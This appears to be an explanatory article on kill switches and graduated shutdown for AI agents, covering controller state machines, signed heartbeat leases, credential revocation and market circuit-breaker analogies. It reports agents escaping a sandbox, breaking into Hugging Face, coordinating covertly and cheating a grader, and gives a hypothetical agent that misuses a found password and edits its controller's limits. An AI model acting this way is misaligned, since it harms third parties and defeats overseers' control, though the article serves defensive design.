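# Kill switches and graduated shutdown mechanisms for AI systems

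## What a kill switch is, and what makes one for AI different

A kill switch is a mechanism for stopping a system quickly in an emergency, outside its normal shutdown procedure. Factories, railways and chemical plants have long had them, and in 2026 US lawmakers proposed requiring them for artificial intelligence (AI). For AI, the term covers more than turning a system off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) includes any measure that rapidly interrupts an AI system or restricts the activities behind an ongoing incident. One example, from *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), is a control that cuts off a system's internet access. A graduated shutdown starts with such restrictions, then pauses the system, and terminates it only if the lesser steps fail or the danger is great.

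### Kill switch, dead man's switch, fail-safe

An escalator has both an ordinary shutdown and a kill switch. At closing time an attendant turns it off with a key, but if a shoe catches in the comb at the top, anyone nearby can hit the red button. An ordinary shutdown takes a machine out of service in an orderly way and leaves it undamaged. A kill switch stops it faster, at the risk of damage, because its designers would rather wreck the machine than let someone be injured. They also make the control conspicuous enough for a panicking bystander to use. Restarting is deliberately harder and requires the key. Engineers call this a latch, meaning that the stop stays in force until an authorised person resets it.

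A dead man's switch halts a machine when a person stops doing something. The user of a walk-behind lawn mower has to keep a lever squeezed against the handle, and on mowers sold in the US since 1982 the blades must stop within three seconds of the user letting go. Nobody has to notice the danger or reach for a button. But something other than an attentive operator can hold the lever. In the Waterfall rail disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver died of a heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which sounds a signal at intervals and brakes the train if the driver does not respond.

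A fail-safe machine goes into a safe state when part of it breaks. In a truck with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a split line brings the truck to a halt. A kill switch may or may not be fail-safe. Engineers usually wire an emergency button as a closed circuit, so that a broken wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button. The drawback is an occasional false trip, a shutdown when nothing was wrong. A safety mechanism fails closed if it stops the system when the mechanism itself breaks, and fails open if it lets the system keep running.

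### Sensing, deciding, acting

With a red button, a person detects the problem and decides to stop the machine, and the button only triggers the shutdown. An automatic stop has to do all three. Feldgoise and colleagues point to the safety instrumented systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants. In such a system, a sensor measures, say, the pressure in a vessel, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes if the pressure is too high. The parts work in series, so if the sensor reads too low, a working valve may not close when it should.

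In an AI system, the sensor is often a monitor, a program (frequently another AI model) that checks the system's actions or reasoning for signs of trouble. A shutdown controller checks for triggers, which are conditions that call for a stricter step, then selects the step and issues the command. A separate component carries out the command by ending a process, cancelling an access key or cutting a connection.

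In the best-known failure of 2026, the sensing failed first. In July, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on those tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

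### How an AI agent runs

An agent is an AI model that takes many actions on its own, using tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a loop that repeatedly calls a model inside an environment. For example, a company might ask an agent to chase its unpaid invoices.

The model is a file of weights, which an article in Lawfare describes as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The weights are stored on servers, usually in a data centre. When the request arrives, the servers' chips use the weights to compute a reply, a process called inference. The reply is only text, but it might include an instruction to search the company's mailbox.

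The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out that search. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists what a harness contains: the loop, the tools, the management of context (the text the model has in front of it) and the guardrails. The harness can open the mailbox because it holds a credential (a key or token that the mail service accepts). It adds the search results to the context and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the job is finished. If there are four hundred debtors, the agent may hand parts of the list to sub-agents, each with its own loop. When the work involves running code, developers often confine it to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

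A stop can act on any of these parts, with very different results. If the company revokes the email credential, the agent keeps reasoning but can't send email. If the company halts the main loop, the sub-agents may keep running unless the harness passes the stop on to them. Cutting power to the servers ends inference for this agent and for every other customer using them. Blocking access to a copy of the weights prevents anyone from restarting the model from that copy, but not from another one.

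In discussing prevention, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that an agent's behaviour depends on four layers working together (model, harness, tools and environment), and that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the model's good training. Whoever orders a stop therefore has to know which layer the problem is in.

### Four differences from a factory machine

A saw has one location and one power supply, but a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Many agents can also run from the same model at once. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left messages for one another on a shared internal server and continued one another's unfinished work, so ending any one run would not have stopped the joint effort.

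Stopping the process also does not undo its effects. A saw cuts nothing more once its blade is still, but the invoice agent's emails remain in four hundred inboxes after it stops. An agent may also have changed a password, published a file or left a program running on somebody else's machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the July attack, the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began changing secrets more widely as a precaution. Some effects cannot be repaired this way. OpenAI's agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and no shutdown can take back what others may have downloaded.

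Speed is harder to judge. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, which moved through its internal clusters over a weekend. Averaged over three full days, that is about four a minute. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the July rate, the agents would have taken more than a hundred further actions in that time. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the more general concern that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Still, the July attack took days. People are too slow to catch each action, but they may be able to end a campaign if something alerts them near its start.

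The fourth difference is that an AI model, unlike a factory saw, can reason about the mechanisms that check it. Some of the July agents went online and read the research paper and the code behind the test they were taking. Most already had the correct answer, obtained by cheating, but they concluded that the scoring program would also check for proof of method, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to get it. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version made no such check. This evidence concerns a scoring program rather than a shutdown mechanism, but an agent could study a shutdown controller's rules in the same way if it could find them.

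Drills are less informative for the same reason. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so a model that stops when told to in a drill may not do so in an emergency. One engineering response is the out-of-band stop, which works through a channel that the AI system neither reads nor controls. Inside Privacy reports that expert opinion varies widely on how likely it is that AI systems will come to evade oversight and resist shutdown.

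### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in followed a month later. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called it "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously" (Fortune, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). By July 23 two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).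 In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of human extinction, the company's chief executive called for slower progress, and a co-founder suggested mandatory kill switches. That same month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to advance a kill switch mandate (Cirrone, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*, 2026). Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026) cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and complain that nobody has made clear what the proposed switches would shut off.

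### The dispute over the word "switch"

Specialists do not agree that "switch" is the right name. Hall asked four of them for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article of September 2026. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality." Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, seemed to disagree, saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable."

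Vermeer's and Nitzberg's positions are closer than they sound. Vermeer had in mind a company that controls the servers and knows where the system is running. He called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do", though he thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Nitzberg outlined a way to make the aspiration real with a dead man's switch, in which each data-centre chip would work only while it kept receiving a message from the authorities every minute.

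Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the metaphor, arguing that so many interconnected technologies are involved that boiling them down to a single switch is "reductive". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. Even people who want kill switches concede much of this. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes it as less a physical switch than a set of safety procedures, and an explainer by the German broadcaster DW speaks of disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, but Scribner reports that its operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

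The term can also refer to national or international policy. Malo Bourgon argued for an "off-switch" in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He meant the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict the development and spread of the most powerful AI, if governments choose to. Apart from the name, this has little in common with cancelling one agent's password.

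Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. In remarks that Giella quotes, he told NBC News that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he wants policymakers to require monitoring instead. The July incident counts against the first part of his claim, since agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers without any person directing them to. His point about shutdown holds up better, because OpenAI could stop the test runs once it understood what was happening, and it began to do so.

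The speakers disagree largely because they have different parts of the mechanism in mind. Vermeer's cable is in the acting part, where he is probably right that the engineering is easy when the servers are known. Kahana and Baker both stressed better monitoring, which is the sensing part. Kahana added that companies must settle their responses in advance, and that without the right policies "they have no prayer". Nitzberg worried about the people who would have to decide, perhaps before they had all the information. Vermeer doubted that a company would use even a trivial switch, because it would lose business and ground to competitors by shutting down. The word "switch" describes the cut well, but not everything that has to happen before it. It also suggests a device with two positions, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle or suspend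 a system as well as shut it down.

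## The steps from restricted operation to termination

The AI Kill Switch Act's graded wording resembles recent engineering designs for controlling agents, several of which are state machines. A state machine is always in exactly one of a small number of states, with rules for moving between them. A traffic light, for example, has three states. In a shutdown controller, each state fixes what the agent can do, and the rules determine which triggers move it to a stricter state and who may return it to a less strict one.

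### Six states

Designers disagree about how many states they need. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, gives an operator little more than running, paused and stopped. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a format in which agents report their condition, has separate labels for an agent with reduced permissions, one isolated after odd behaviour, and one suspended for review. A fairly full ladder looks like this:

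| State | What the agent can still do | What moves it to a stricter state | Who may move it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything its job allows | Unusual speed, spending or errors | |
| Throttled | The same work, more slowly or under a spending cap | Nobody answers the alert, or the behaviour gets worse | The controller, after a quiet period |
| Restricted | Read but not write, or work without a network | Nobody answers, or the agent tries to get round the restriction | The operator on duty |
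| Paused | Nothing, though its work stays in memory | Nobody answers, or the pause does not hold | The operator, after a review |
| Isolated | Nothing beyond one sealed machine, without credentials | A person's decision, or signs of activity outside the machine | Two people, once they know the cause |
| Terminated | Nothing | | Nobody; a new run needs new approval |

Throttling suits faults that look like ordinary work. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recounts how two of four research agents passed messages back and forth for eleven days while every health check passed. Nobody noticed until someone opened the $47,000 invoice. At the average rate of spending, a daily cap of $500 would have taken effect within three hours.

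Isolation ranks above pausing, although both leave the agent idle, because a pause usually relies on the agent's own software. In *enclawed*, the agent's code checks between actions whether an operator has paused it and, if so, waits. Code that never reaches the check keeps running. Isolation cuts the agent's network access and cancels its credentials from outside, so it doesn't depend on that software. If a pause fails, the controller should isolate the agent instead of sending another pause command.

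*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running many agents, requires a terminated agent to leave its final state and evidence behind. People need these to find out what went wrong and which of the agent's actions to undo.

### Rules for moving between states

Each state milder than isolation needs a timer that moves the agent to the next, stricter state unless a person responds. Without one, if the controller throttles an agent at three in the morning and nobody answers the alert, the agent stays throttled until somebody wakes up, and the stricter states go unused. An isolated agent can wait until morning because it can no longer reach anything, and terminating it automatically might lose evidence for no gain.

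Timers can also delay a controller's response. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a ladder of restrictions for the software tools that AI agents use to run phone networks. Each tool has a trust score out of 100. In the paper's worked example, a faulty update makes a tool recommend antenna settings that stray from the approved ones, and its score drops to 82. Worse network performance lowers the score to 72. A further anomaly lowers it to 69, below the limit of 70, so the controller starts watching the tool more closely. By default, the controller must then wait 24 hours before it can make the tool read-only, and the tool must be read-only for four hours before the controller can revoke it. Even if a trusted tool's score falls from 80 to 20, the controller moves it only one step.

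The waits in the Ericsson paper are meant to keep a passing dip during planned maintenance from cutting off a useful tool, and they are reasonable for that purpose. They would be disastrous if an agent were breaking into another company's servers. At the average rate of July's Hugging Face intrusion, the agent could take more than 5,000 further actions before the controller made it read-only. An operator can shorten the first wait or rewrite the policy, but only if they are awake to do it. Waiting makes sense when evidence builds up gradually. But some single acts, such as an attempt to change the controller's own settings, are reason enough to terminate the agent at once, so the controller needs to be able to skip the remaining steps.

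Returning to normal operation should be harder than moving toward termination. In the Ericsson design, a tool can regain full trust automatically only from the mildest step. From read-only, it needs an operator's approval, and after revocation, someone must also have addressed the root cause. In *enclawed*, a stopped session cannot restart. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* lets an agent set its own governance state, which is useful when the agent is reporting trouble, but a shutdown controller must prevent the agent from lifting its own restrictions.

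Even the mildest step needs some protection against repeatedly switching on and off. Suppose a controller throttles an agent for sending more than five emails a minute and releases it as soon as the rate drops below five. Throttling lowers the rate, so the controller releases the agent, which speeds up again, and the cycle may repeat indefinitely. The usual solution, also used in thermostats, is a gap between the two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. This controller could throttle the agent above five emails a minute and release it only after half an hour below two. It also has to count attempted emails, because throttling keeps the sending rate low even if the agent is still trying to send more.

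The last rule is probation. An agent that resumes after a pause returns to the throttled state, and for about a day any trigger immediately pauses it again. The operator may have misread the cause of the pause, and that mistake would show in the first hours after a restart.

### One agent, minute by minute

Put together, the rules are short:

```
steps, mildest first: normal, throttled, restricted,
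                      paused, isolated, terminated
patience: throttled 5 min, restricted 5 min, paused 30 min

every second:
    needed = strictest step that any active trigger calls for
    if readings are missing, or any trigger fires on probation:
        needed = at least paused

    if needed is stricter than state:
        state = needed                  # may skip steps
        alert the operator
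    else if alert unanswered for longer than patience[state]:
        state = next stricter step
        alert the operator
    else if state is throttled, alert answered,
            probation over, and 30 quiet minutes passed:
        state = normal

on reset by an authorised person, with the cause on record:
    if state is restricted, paused or isolated:
        state = throttled
        probation = 24 hours
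```

The line about missing readings makes the controller fail closed. *Faramesh* (2026) applies the same principle to each action an agent proposes, blocking it unless there is a valid record of a decision. This is easy to get wrong. In the simplest of Hemingway's test programs, the agent checks an external stop flag before each step but keeps running if the flag is missing.

The agent from the earlier example, which chases a company's four hundred unpaid invoices, starts at 9:00. At 9:12 it tries to send fourteen emails in a minute, and the controller throttles it to one a minute and alerts the operator, who is in a meeting. At 9:17 the timer runs out and the agent loses permission to send email. It can still read the mailbox, and it finds a colleague's password in an old message. At 9:19 it tries to send from the colleague's account. The harness blocks the attempt and the controller pauses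 the agent.

The operator answers at 9:26 and finds that a faulty export had listed every debtor three times, which made the agent appear far behind. By 9:50 the operator has corrected the list, changed the password and recorded the cause, and the agent resumes on probation at one email a minute. At 10:04 the agent opens the controller's settings file and tries to raise its own limit. The controller revokes its credentials, ends the process and its sub-agents, and keeps the logs. The operator cannot resume this run and should not want to, because the faulty export explains why the agent was hurrying but doesn't explain what it did with the password.

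### When the incident outgrows one company

The steps so far depend on the company knowing where its agent is running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers cases in which an AI system already operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. Where regaining control would be impossible, the only remedy is preparation that keeps such cases from arising. The responses fall into three classes of severity, each shutting down a wider area. Class 0 covers anything up to a single data centre. Class 1 reaches whole cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves it for an imminent takeover.

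Within each class, the response depends on the cause. Some losses of control are accidental, as when many agents react to one another faster than people can follow, like trading programs in a flash crash. Breaking the connection ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that are installed in advance, trip without human approval and reset quickly. Other cases are adversarial, meaning the AI system is working against the people trying to contain it. In these cases people authorise each measure, starting with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, and harsher measures are authorised at higher levels of government. Each measure stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone, since a hidden copy of the system could start up again as soon as the measures were lifted.

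Two of the framework's rules also apply directly to a single company's controller: a circuit breaker should fail closed, and systems that come back online should start in a diagnostic "safe mode".

The framework's weak point is classifying incidents. It leaves out detection and verification, but responders need to know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial before they can choose between a quick-reset breaker and a held escalation. The July intrusion would have been hard to classify because the agents' coordination looked accidental but their attack on Hugging Face did not. In practice, responders would do better to trip the breaker first and treat the incident as adversarial, with no quick reset, until someone shows otherwise.

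Gruetzemacher's threshold for moving up a class is that the damage from the incident should be roughly as great as the damage the containment would do. Another problem with this threshold is that responders who wait for it will act late if the incident is spreading, because the damage so far is a poor guide to the damage to come. Expected damage would be a better measure, though much harder to agree on in a crisis.

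### What stock markets learned about thresholds

Gruetzemacher models the automatic kind on the stock market, whose graduated stop is well documented. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day. Under the present rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous close halts all trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

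Getting to those numbers took 24 years. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared for the regulator, the first triggers were drops of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then worth about 12% and 19%. As the index rose, those point drops became smaller in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by October 27 of that year the lower one equaled a fall of only 4.5%. It halted trading that day for half an hour, and within 24 minutes of reopening the market hit the second trigger and closed for the day. Many in the industry thought that setting the triggers so low and so close together had added to the selling. The exchanges replaced these with triggers of 10, 20 and 30%, which proved too loose in the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% in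 minutes without setting off a halt. The current levels date from 2012. Limits on an agent's actions per minute will probably need the same repeated adjustment as agents get faster.

The pandemic put the rules to a real test in March 2020, triggering the 7% breaker on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th, the breaker tripped after one second of trading. Each time, all of the more than 9,000 listed stocks halted promptly. The futures exchange in Chicago took about a minute longer because its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. About 4,400 contracts were traded during the delay. An AI company that relies on a cloud provider to complete a stop might face a similar delay.

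On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, but it never reached 13%. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, and a study by the exchanges' trade association, reported by DerivSource, also found that selling pressure eased afterwards. Both findings come from the industry that runs the breakers, and neither can show what would have happened without them. Hui Chen, an MIT finance professor quoted in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, saw no obvious dysfunction as the market neared the trigger and thought it "probably would have been fine without the trading halts."

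### China's four days and the magnet effect

China introduced its own breaker on January 1, 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. On January 4, the first trading day, the market hit the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the market hit the second threshold at 1:33. On January 7, trading halted at 9:42 a.m., resumed for about a minute, and ended for the day at 9:58. The regulator suspended the scheme that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect."

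Economists call the suspected mechanism the magnet effect. A trader who might need to sell and expects the market to close soon sells now. Others do the same, the price falls faster, and the closure becomes more likely because people expected it. Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. As the market approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, and demand to trade rose with no matching rise in supply. The chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility did not increase. In a comparison period before the breaker existed, distance from the same levels made no difference to jumps, even though that period included a fall big enough to have tripped the breaker.

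*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the US, based on a mathematical model and data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared a trigger, and the rise in volatility sped up close to the trigger.

*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, however, found no magnet effect between China's two thresholds. The US working group found none at 7% or 13%, and had no data for 20%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on March 11, 2020, before turning back, and that on the halt days it passed 7% but stopped short of 13%. A magnet effect could still have existed, because whether the index reached a threshold is little indication of how people traded as it came close. Jian and colleagues tested the trading itself and had a comparison period, so their evidence is more convincing, though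 it comes from four days in one unusual market.

Traders rush because they know where the threshold is and lose something if a halt stops them. An AI agent that has an unfinished task and can see its controller's rules would be in a similar position. It might hurry through its remaining actions before the next step took effect, or stay just below the threshold. This is an analogy, since the market studies did not test AI agents, but the remedies economists suggest are easy to copy. Chen advises against tight thresholds and against relying on price alone, and *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that triggering a halt by volatility instead of a price level would weaken the effect. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a controller that responds to signs of disorder in the agent's behaviour as well as to a published count of its actions.

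South Korea has recently had the opposite problem: its first step is triggered so often that people doubt it works. This mildest measure, the "sidecar", suspends computerised program trading for five minutes. Stricter halts follow when an index falls 8, 15 and 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). By July 30, 2026, the sidecar had been triggered 43 times on the main market since January, compared with 26 times in the 2008 crisis, and Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reported complaints that shares often kept falling until they triggered the circuit breaker. But the exchange had triggered only eight circuit breakers by July 29 (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026), so most sidecars did not lead to one. This doesn't show that sidecars calmed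 the market, since prices might have turned anyway and sidecars are also triggered when prices are rising.

### Steps or a single stop

The main argument for graduated steps is that they make mistaken shutdowns less costly. TechTarget, a technology publisher, advises companies not to use "a sledgehammer when a scalpel will do", because a slightly misbehaving agent does not justify stopping the whole system. A step is worth taking when the probability that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm the step would prevent, exceeds the cost of the step. Suppose a real incident would cost $100,000, stopping everything would prevent all of it but cost $25,000 in lost work, and throttling would prevent half of it for $1,000. A company with only a kill switch should use it when the alarm is at least 25% likely to be real. If the company can also throttle the system, it should do so when that probability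 is between 2% and 48%, and stop everything when it is higher.

A company that can throttle its AI system should respond to much weaker evidence than one that can only shut it down. It is also more likely to respond at all, because a mistake by the person on duty would have less serious consequences. Gruetzemacher makes the same point on a larger scale, arguing that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect society to keep functioning well through it.

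But the calculation changes when throttling wouldn't prevent the harm. An agent about to publish a stolen password needs only one action, so limiting it to one action a minute doesn't help. A single stop is also simpler to build and test. Six states allow fifteen different moves to a stricter state, all of which should be tested, while an on/off switch has only one. Passing through intermediate states also delays the stop. With a single stop set to the same trigger, the invoice agent would have halted at 9:12, sent up to five fewer emails, and never looked for a password.

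Restricting an agent in steps can also warn it. An agent that loses the right to send email can infer that it has been detected, and it may still have minutes in which to act. Gruetzemacher's framework is open to this objection because it reserves the slower, stepwise response for the systems most able to exploit a delay. It makes sense to go slowly at the scale of Class 1 and Class 2, because nobody would let a program black out a region on its own judgment. That reason mostly disappears inside one data centre, where a full stop does little harm compared with what an adversarial system could do. On clear evidence of tampering or escape, the controller should therefore go directly to a full stop. Where the evidence is weaker, the controller can start with a step the agent is unlikely to notice, such as closer monitoring, and hold back visible restrictions until it is ready to impose several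 at once.

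## Shutdown when authentication is lost

All the steps from throttling to termination depend on a command reaching the system. If the network is down, or a thief has moved the servers to an unknown building, the command never arrives and the system keeps running. Engineers can avoid this by designing the system to run only while it keeps receiving cryptographically signed permission from someone with authority. This is a form of dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go of a lever. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that AI chips need this kind of switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

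### A signed heartbeat, step by step

The proof usually arrives as a heartbeat, a short message that the authority sends at fixed intervals. Each heartbeat renews a lease, a permission to run that expires unless it is renewed. If the heartbeat doesn't arrive, the machine stops. In ordinary server monitoring, by contrast, the machine sends the heartbeats, and its operators investigate if the heartbeats stop.

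Take the agent that chases unpaid invoices. A gate, which is a small program outside the agent's control, sits between the agent and its tools and lets calls through only while the lease is valid. Every ten seconds, the gate tries to renew the lease:

1. The gate generates a random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the company's signing server. The number is new each time, so a recording of yesterday's approval is useless. With the 128-bit challenges in Petrie's design, the chance of repeating an earlier one is below one in a trillion trillion, even after trillions of approvals.
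2. The signing server checks that it has no order to stop this agent, then signs the challenge with a private key. The gate holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. An agent that managed to read the gate's files still could not forge an approval.
3. The gate checks the signature and confirms that the reply answers its latest challenge. This stops anyone from intercepting an approval and saving it for later.
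4. If the reply is valid, the gate renews the lease for 30 seconds, counted from when it sent the challenge. Counting from the reply's arrival would let a delayed reply buy extra time.
5. If no valid reply comes before the 30 seconds run out, the lease expires and the gate blocks all further calls. A restarted gate has no lease, so restarting it does not get round the stop.

East Germany's railway also adopted unpredictable challenges after serious accidents in which drivers fell asleep but the pedal somehow kept moving. Its new device made the driver acknowledge a light at random times.

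A valid signature doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention. A server that signs every challenge automatically can keep the system running unsupervised, just as the driver's slumped body held the pedal down at Waterfall. The server should therefore sign only while the monitors are running and no severe alert has gone unanswered.

### How long an agent can run without permission

Suppose the company withdraws permission at noon. The server signs nothing after that, so the gate's last lease began at noon or earlier. This gives an upper limit:

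longest unauthorised run = lease length + clock error + time to stop

With a 30-second lease, a clock error of one second and two seconds to end the call in progress, the limit is 33 seconds. At the average rate of July's Hugging Face intrusion, an agent could take about two actions in that time. The limit holds even if the network fails completely, whereas a stop command needs a working connection. But the limit applies only to actions that pass through the gate, so a program that the agent has already left on someone else's machine can keep running after the lease expires.

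An attacker could also extend a lease by slowing the clock that measures it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for chips with built-in, tamper-resistant controls, therefore places the clock under tamper detection. Petrie's main design doesn't need a clock. Each licence adds to an allowance, which falls by one with every operation, and the chip's essential functions stop when it reaches zero. This limits how much work a chip can do without permission, but not when the work happens, so the allowance on a chip left idle with the power on could be used later.

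### False trips

Short leases limit the harm an agent can do, but they also stop agents that have done nothing wrong, because networks lose messages. Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random and the gate trips after three misses in a row. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At one heartbeat every ten seconds, a million heartbeats take about 116 days, so each agent trips falsely about once in that time. A company with 1,000 agents would have 8.6 false trips a day. The same calculation for other settings gives:

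| Misses in a row before a trip | Silence allowed | False trips, one agent | False trips, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | One in 28 hours | 864 a day |
| 3 | 30 seconds | One in 116 days | 8.6 a day |
| 4 | 40 seconds | One in 32 years | One in 12 days |
| 5 | 50 seconds | One in 3,200 years | One in 3 years |

Waiting for five missed heartbeats instead of three nearly eliminates false trips, but lets a harmful agent run for 20 more seconds. The company could avoid this delay by sending a heartbeat every six seconds. Five misses would then fit within the original 30 seconds, and the whole fleet would have about one false trip in two years.

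Those figures are based on independent losses, but real losses tend to come in bursts. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after one loss the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of being lost too. Each agent would then miss three in a row about every two hours, and five in a row about every nine hours.

A failure at the signing server affects every agent at once. If a broken router or jamming makes the server unreachable for just over a minute, all 1,000 agents stop under any setting in the table. One such outage a month would cause 1,000 false trips a month, whereas the table predicts one every three years for the most tolerant setting. A company should therefore base the lease length on its record of past outages rather than its average rate of lost messages.

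A second signing server on a separate network would make false trips less likely, although it would also give thieves a second place to steal a key. The company can also make false trips less disruptive by having an expired lease pause the agents instead of terminating them. One operator can then release them all after confirming that an outage caused the expiry.

### Expiry and revocation

When a company knows that an agent is doing harm, it shouldn't wait for the lease to run out. It can revoke the agent's credentials by telling every service that accepts them to stop doing so. Revocation can take effect within moments, but only at the services that receive the message, so a sound design also keeps expiry as a backstop, which is slower but needs no message.

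In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose such a combination for agents that do business between companies. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) ties each agent to a registered record that identifies the person or company legally responsible for the agent. Each participating company runs a gate that approves or blocks every act. When the responsible party withdraws an agent's authority, AULA pushes the revocation to every gate that holds a credential derived from the agent's record. A trading partner that misses the message can rely on the credential only until it expires.

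An agent that delegates work gives each sub-agent a credential derived from its own, so cancelling the agent's credential also invalidates those of every sub-agent below it, and nobody has to find them first. Leases need a similar rule, that none may outlast its parent's. Without it, an agent could grant its sub-agent a full 30-second lease just before its own expired, and the sub-agent could do the same for a sub-agent of its own. The last one could still be running almost 90 seconds after the company withdrew permission. The rule keeps the limit at 30 seconds however long the chain is. AULA similarly requires each delegated credential to stay within the limits of the one it came from.

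AULA removes an agent's authority but doesn't necessarily halt it. If an agent copies itself outside the rules, the copy has no derived credential to cancel and can keep running. Participating companies would turn the copy away, but others might not. Revoking the invoice agent's credentials also wouldn't have cancelled the colleague's password that the agent found in an old email.

Under common law, a company can be bound by a deal an agent makes after the agent's authority has been revoked, if the other party had no notice of the change. AULA therefore records when the authority ended, when each partner learned of it and when the agent stopped. It also delays revocation until any notice period in the parties' contract has passed. That delay may suit a commercial dispute, but a break-in should trigger immediate revocation. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation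 of the proposal among their open questions.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever has the private key can keep the system running. Petrie considers two attacks on this key. A thief who copies it can issue unlimited licences, which makes the off-switch useless. An attacker who destroys every copy prevents further renewals, which permanently disables the chips. Backups in several places protect against destruction but give thieves more targets, so Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key.

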